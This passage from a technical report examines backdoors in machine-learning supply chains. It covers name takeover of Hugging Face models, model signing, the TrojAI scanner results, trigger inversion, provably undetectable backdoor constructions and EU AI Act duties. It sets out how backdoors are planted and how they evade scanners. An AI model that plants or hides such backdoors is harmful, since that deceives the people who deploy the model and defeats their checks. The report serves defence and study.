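A dishonest vendor could use either FLIP or GCB and then sign the poisoned label file. The signature would prove only that the vendor delivered those labels, which could help the buyer in a dispute but wouldn't protect the classifier.

Signing earlier in the process catches more tampering. If annotators sign their votes when they submit them, the buyer can repeat the merging of votes, and any votes an intruder later edits in the vendor's database will fail the signature check. This doesn't help if the vendor holds all the annotators' keys.

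### A trusted name that points to another party's model

Many programs fetch a model by name alone. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, showed how an attacker can take over such a name.

On Hugging Face, a model's name consists of its author and its title, as in "DentalAI/toothfAIry", a fictional example from Saraf and Balassiano. If DentalAI deletes its account, anyone can register the name "DentalAI". An attacker who does so can upload a different model under the old title, and every program that still downloads "DentalAI/toothfAIry" will get the attacker's version.

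In this case the programs stop working between the deletion and the takeover, so somebody may notice. The change is harder to spot if DentalAI first transfers its models to another company. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and the programs keep working. Once DentalAI deletes its account and an attacker registers the old name, the redirection ends and the programs fetch the attacker's model without any outage.

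Saraf and Balassiano found several models that Google's Vertex AI catalogue still listed as verified although their authors no longer existed on Hugging Face. They registered one of the abandoned author names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their servers. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container that ran it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects, and vulnerable models on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without an author and blocking their deployment on Vertex AI.

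These were demonstrations, and the uploaded models contained hostile code instead of a hidden trigger. But a teacher altered with DAR or BackWeak could reach victims the same way. It might also go undetected for longer, since a scanner that looks for malicious code would not flag its weights.

Pinning a model to one exact version prevents the substitution. The developer requests that version by its commit identifier, which the version-control system Git computes by hashing the stored files and their history. An attacker who has taken over the name can't upload a different model under the old identifier, so the download fails. Pinning doesn't show that the chosen version was safe, and it also keeps the developer from receiving the supplier's later corrections.

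A signature is more flexible, because a developer can accept any new version that the original supplier has signed. The attacker owns the name but can't sign as the supplier without the supplier's private key. But the developer must already know whose signature to expect, and must have learned this from somewhere other than the model's page, which the attacker now controls.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend that developers pin models, keep a checked copy in their own storage, and search their code, including comments and default settings, for abandoned names. They don't list signature checks, perhaps because few public models were signed when they wrote.

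### Model signing and bills of materials

In June 2025, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues presented a common format for signing models in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, developed the format with companies including Google and NVIDIA. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, the software hashes every file in a model and lists the file paths and hashes in a manifest, which the publisher then signs. A team could sign a folder of images and labels in the same way.

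Publishers can sign with an ordinary key pair, with a certificate they issue themselves, or through Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives commands for version 1.0 of the signing tool that require the person checking a model to name the signer they expect. Otherwise, an attacker's valid signature would pass.

The clearest example of adoption is NVIDIA, which has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF has also worked with Kaggle on an experiment to make signing easier for people who upload models. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) describes further standardisation as future work. A signature only protects developers if they check it before loading the model, and it is unclear how many do.

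Signing also leaves the second question open. OpenSSF warns that nothing on hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its makers intended during training. A bill of materials, which software companies already use to list the components in their products, is meant to fill part of this gap. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for such lists, now have fields for models and datasets.

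For a distilled classifier, a useful list would give the exact version and hash of the teacher, the distillation images, the source of any other labels, and the model whose weights the student started from. It should also record the temperature and the weight given to the teacher's outputs, since both strongly affected how much of BackWeak's backdoor reached the student. If somebody later discovers a backdoor in a popular teacher, the owners of its students can use the list to find out whether they are affected. Without the list they may never know, because a student's weights don't include its teacher's name.

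The list can still be wrong, because the supplier writes it and can leave out a teacher or give the wrong dataset. A signature on the list identifies who made these claims but doesn't verify them.

### How TrojAI tested model scanners

A team that can't trace a model's history can still examine the model itself. From 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to find out how well automatic scanners detect backdoors, which the programme calls trojans. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026), describes the results.

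The programme's test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Nearly 6,500 of the models were image classifiers for five rounds of detection tests. Research teams received some of the models for practice and then submitted their scanners as finished software. NIST ran each scanner offline on hidden models, so nobody could help it by inspecting a model by hand.

Two methods dominated. One, weight analysis, computes statistics from the weights of each layer without running the model on any images. These statistics include the weights' average, extremes and singular values (which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions). A classifier trained on models known to be clean or backdoored then uses them to judge whether the model has a backdoor. The method is fast, and its AUROC for telling backdoored models from clean ones reached 0.99 in rounds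 with small models for malware detection and simple games, but only 0.75 in a round of object detectors. Reese and colleagues explain that a backdoor in a large network can consist of many small weight changes, none of which stands out.

If the attacker started from a public model, a scanner can subtract the original weights and examine only the difference, which makes scanning much easier. This could help against a teacher altered by fine-tuning, as in BackWeak, if the owner can identify and obtain the original.

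Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's answers. In a simple version for image classifiers, the scanner takes some clean pictures x and a suspected target class, and looks for a pattern p and a mask m, which sets where the pattern covers the picture, that will

minimise: average loss for the target class on (1 − m) × x + m × p, plus λ × size of m

The first part favours patterns that make the model predict the target class, and the second favours small ones. The scanner repeats the search for every class. If it takes a patch of about 90 pixels to make the model classify arbitrary pictures as most classes, but only 9 pixels for "deer", the model probably has a backdoor with deer as the target class.

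Trigger inversion takes far more computing time, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach. The table lists its AUROC in the image rounds.

| Round | Best team | Weakest team listed |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
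| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – |

If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a scanner with an AUROC of 0.90 catches about 57% of backdoored models, not 90%, when its threshold is set to flag 5% of clean models. In TrojAI's even mix of clean and backdoored models, more than nine in ten of the models it flags would have backdoors. In a repository of 10,000 models, 100 of them backdoored, the scanner would find 57, miss 43 and wrongly flag 495 clean models, so only about one in ten flagged models would have a backdoor.

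### Where the scans failed

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. A scanner that searches for a pattern with a strong effect will also find universal adversarial perturbations, such as the ADBA trigger on CIFAR-10. The test teams tried to reduce false alarms by making their models accurate and fairly resistant to such patterns, but a model from a public repository may be neither.

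Clean models also learn shortcuts. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that treats grass as a sign of a cow because it has seen cows mostly on grass. They call these shortcuts "natural trojans" because an attacker can exploit them like planted triggers. An alarm caused by such a shortcut is a useful warning about the model, but it isn't evidence of tampering.

Many scanners had overfit to one round. A scanner from the team ARM-UCSD did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Some other teams' later scanners generalised better. Reese and colleagues found that scanners often still worked when the network design changed but were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. An attacker who trains a teacher chooses those settings, and the learning rate determined whether BackWeak's backdoor reached the student.

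The image rounds also leave the attacks in this report mostly untested. TrojAI's test teams planted their backdoors in the usual way, by adding triggers to training images and changing the labels. Scanners that examine only the finished model don't depend on how the backdoor was planted, so they might detect FLIP's corner patches. But trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is small in the model's feature space and the same from picture to picture. GCB redraws every picture differently, so it may not fit that assumption. A search for the trigger would find little in SCAR's teacher, because the teacher classifies triggered pictures correctly.

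Scanners had mixed results on backdoors that work only some of the time. In a round of models that answer questions about a text, AUROC typically fell by less than 0.05 when the hidden models had weaker backdoors. In a later round with large language models, four scanners had perfect scores on strong backdoors, but the worst of them did no better than guessing on 12 models with weaker ones. That is a small sample, and nobody ran the same comparison on image classifiers.

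Even when a scanner recovers a trigger, a person may not recognise it. In a 2024 competition, researchers tried to reconstruct known and secret triggers from one ImageNet classifier, and 100 people picked what each reconstruction showed from eight options. With a method by some of the TrojAI researchers, 92% recognised a clownfish patch and 82% a smiley. Only 5% recognised triggers that gave the whole picture the texture of wood grain or elephant skin, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. FLIP's wave pattern and GCB's colour changes also cover the whole picture, so they might be just as hard to recognise.

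One of the more successful methods for teams with little data distils the suspicious model into several students and tests whether they differ from it more than expected. The method assumes that distillation removes the backdoor, which is reasonable for ordinary backdoors. But a teacher altered with DAR passes its backdoor on to its students, so they may resemble it too closely for the test to flag it. TrojAI didn't test this case.

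The programme also tried to repair models, and scored each repair by its fidelity:

fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of clean accuracy kept)

A repair scores 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.93 if it cuts attack success from 100% to 5% and keeps 98% of the model's accuracy. One method reached 0.94 in the image round of June 2024. Reese and colleagues still call complete trojan removal unsolved, because a defender can't be sure that nothing is left.

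### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even better scanners may miss some backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can build backdoors that no efficient test can find, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

The first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a hidden check for whether the faintest details of the input contain a valid signature for the rest of it. If they do, the model outputs the attacker's chosen answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. Anyone without the private key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the original and altered models differ. Even after seeing several triggered inputs, someone without the key can't make a new one.

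This defeats any test that uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The proof doesn't cover a buyer who can read the weights and may notice the part that checks signatures.

The altered teacher gives the same outputs as the original on every clean picture the owner could realistically have, so a student trained only on those outputs would not inherit this backdoor. (A student that starts from the teacher's weights or copies its internal features doesn't have this protection.) The backdoors that are hardest to find by querying a teacher are therefore among the least able to pass to a student. To pass to a student, DAR and BackWeak have to change the teacher's answers on ordinary pictures.

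The second construction withstands inspection of the weights and the training data, but covers only particular kinds of model. One of them, random Fourier features, computes many values of the form

cos(2π(w · x + b))

from an input x, with randomly drawn w and b, and then adds them up with trained weights. The sign of the total gives the class. The attacker picks a secret direction s and draws each w so that w · s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The total changes sign too, and so does the answer.

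The attacker otherwise trains the model honestly on the prescribed data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that telling these rigged random numbers from genuine ones would require an efficient solution to a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as some well-studied problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). They prove a similar result for simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights. Neither proof covers a ResNet trained in the ordinary way.

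This construction works only if the attacker chooses the random numbers. It can therefore affect a team that downloads a finished model, but not one that trains its own classifier on bought labels, because that team draws the numbers itself. Goldwasser and colleagues also consider adding random noise to every input to disrupt the trigger, but this works reliably only if the owner knows how large the attacker's changes are.

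They suggest that backdoors planted by poisoned data would probably be detectable, citing the success of spectral signatures. FLIP, published a year later, weakens that argument because spectral signatures failed to stop most of FLIP's stronger attacks. That result covers only one detector, so it doesn't prove that every detector would fail.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a better reason to think poisoning has limits. To plant a backdoor by poisoning, an attacker uses labelled examples to teach a model which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with the same number of these examples can train a model in the same way to recognise the trigger about as well. The poisoned model therefore can't learn a rule for spotting the trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn from examples. In Kaneko's tests on language models, the attacker's and defender's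 success rates rose together when the secret rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The result is about reconstructing the trigger rule from examples, which an owner who doesn't suspect an attack won't have. The basic proof also assumes that training and test examples come from the same mix of inputs, including triggered ones, but FLIP's training images contain no trigger. An extension covers training data that an attacker computes from triggered examples. It may apply to FLIP's labels, because the attacker derives them from a network trained on triggered images.

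### What the EU AI Act and government guidance ask for

The EU's AI Act addresses both labels and pretrained models, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as certain biometric systems and medical devices. Article 10 requires a provider's data governance for training, validation and test data to cover annotation and labelling, and requires the data to be as free of errors as possible. It sets no maximum error rate and doesn't explicitly require a label audit.

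Article 15's security rules require providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data or the "pre-trained components used in training". A downloaded teacher is such a component, though the article doesn't mention distillation. Wrong labels count as manipulated training data if someone planted them deliberately. A lawyer might dispute whether the rules cover a vendor the provider hired to write the labels, because the article's general requirement refers to attacks by unauthorised third parties, but the more specific sentence on poisoning contains no such limit.

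The Act's list of technical documentation is more direct than either article. Providers must describe where the training data came from, how it was labelled, and how they used pretrained systems from third parties. This description comes close to a bill of materials, although the Act doesn't require hashes or signatures.

None of these duties applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to explain how providers can comply. Their guidance could settle how much checking of labels and teacher models is enough.

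In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued voluntary guidance called *AI Data Security*. It recommends tracking where data comes from, using hashes to check that nobody has altered it, and signing trusted revisions. It also advises organisations to consider asking suppliers of datasets and foundation models to certify that their products contain no data known to be compromised.

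| Text | Labels | Teacher models | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Named explicitly | Not named | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Covered as training data | Covered as pretrained components | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, technical documentation | Labelling procedures named | Third-party pretrained systems named | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
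| *AI Data Security* | Covered as data | Foundation models covered | Voluntary |

*AI Data Security* suggests asking the vendor for an assurance that the data contains nothing known to be compromised. This is weak protection, because a vendor who poisoned the data without being caught can truthfully give that assurance.
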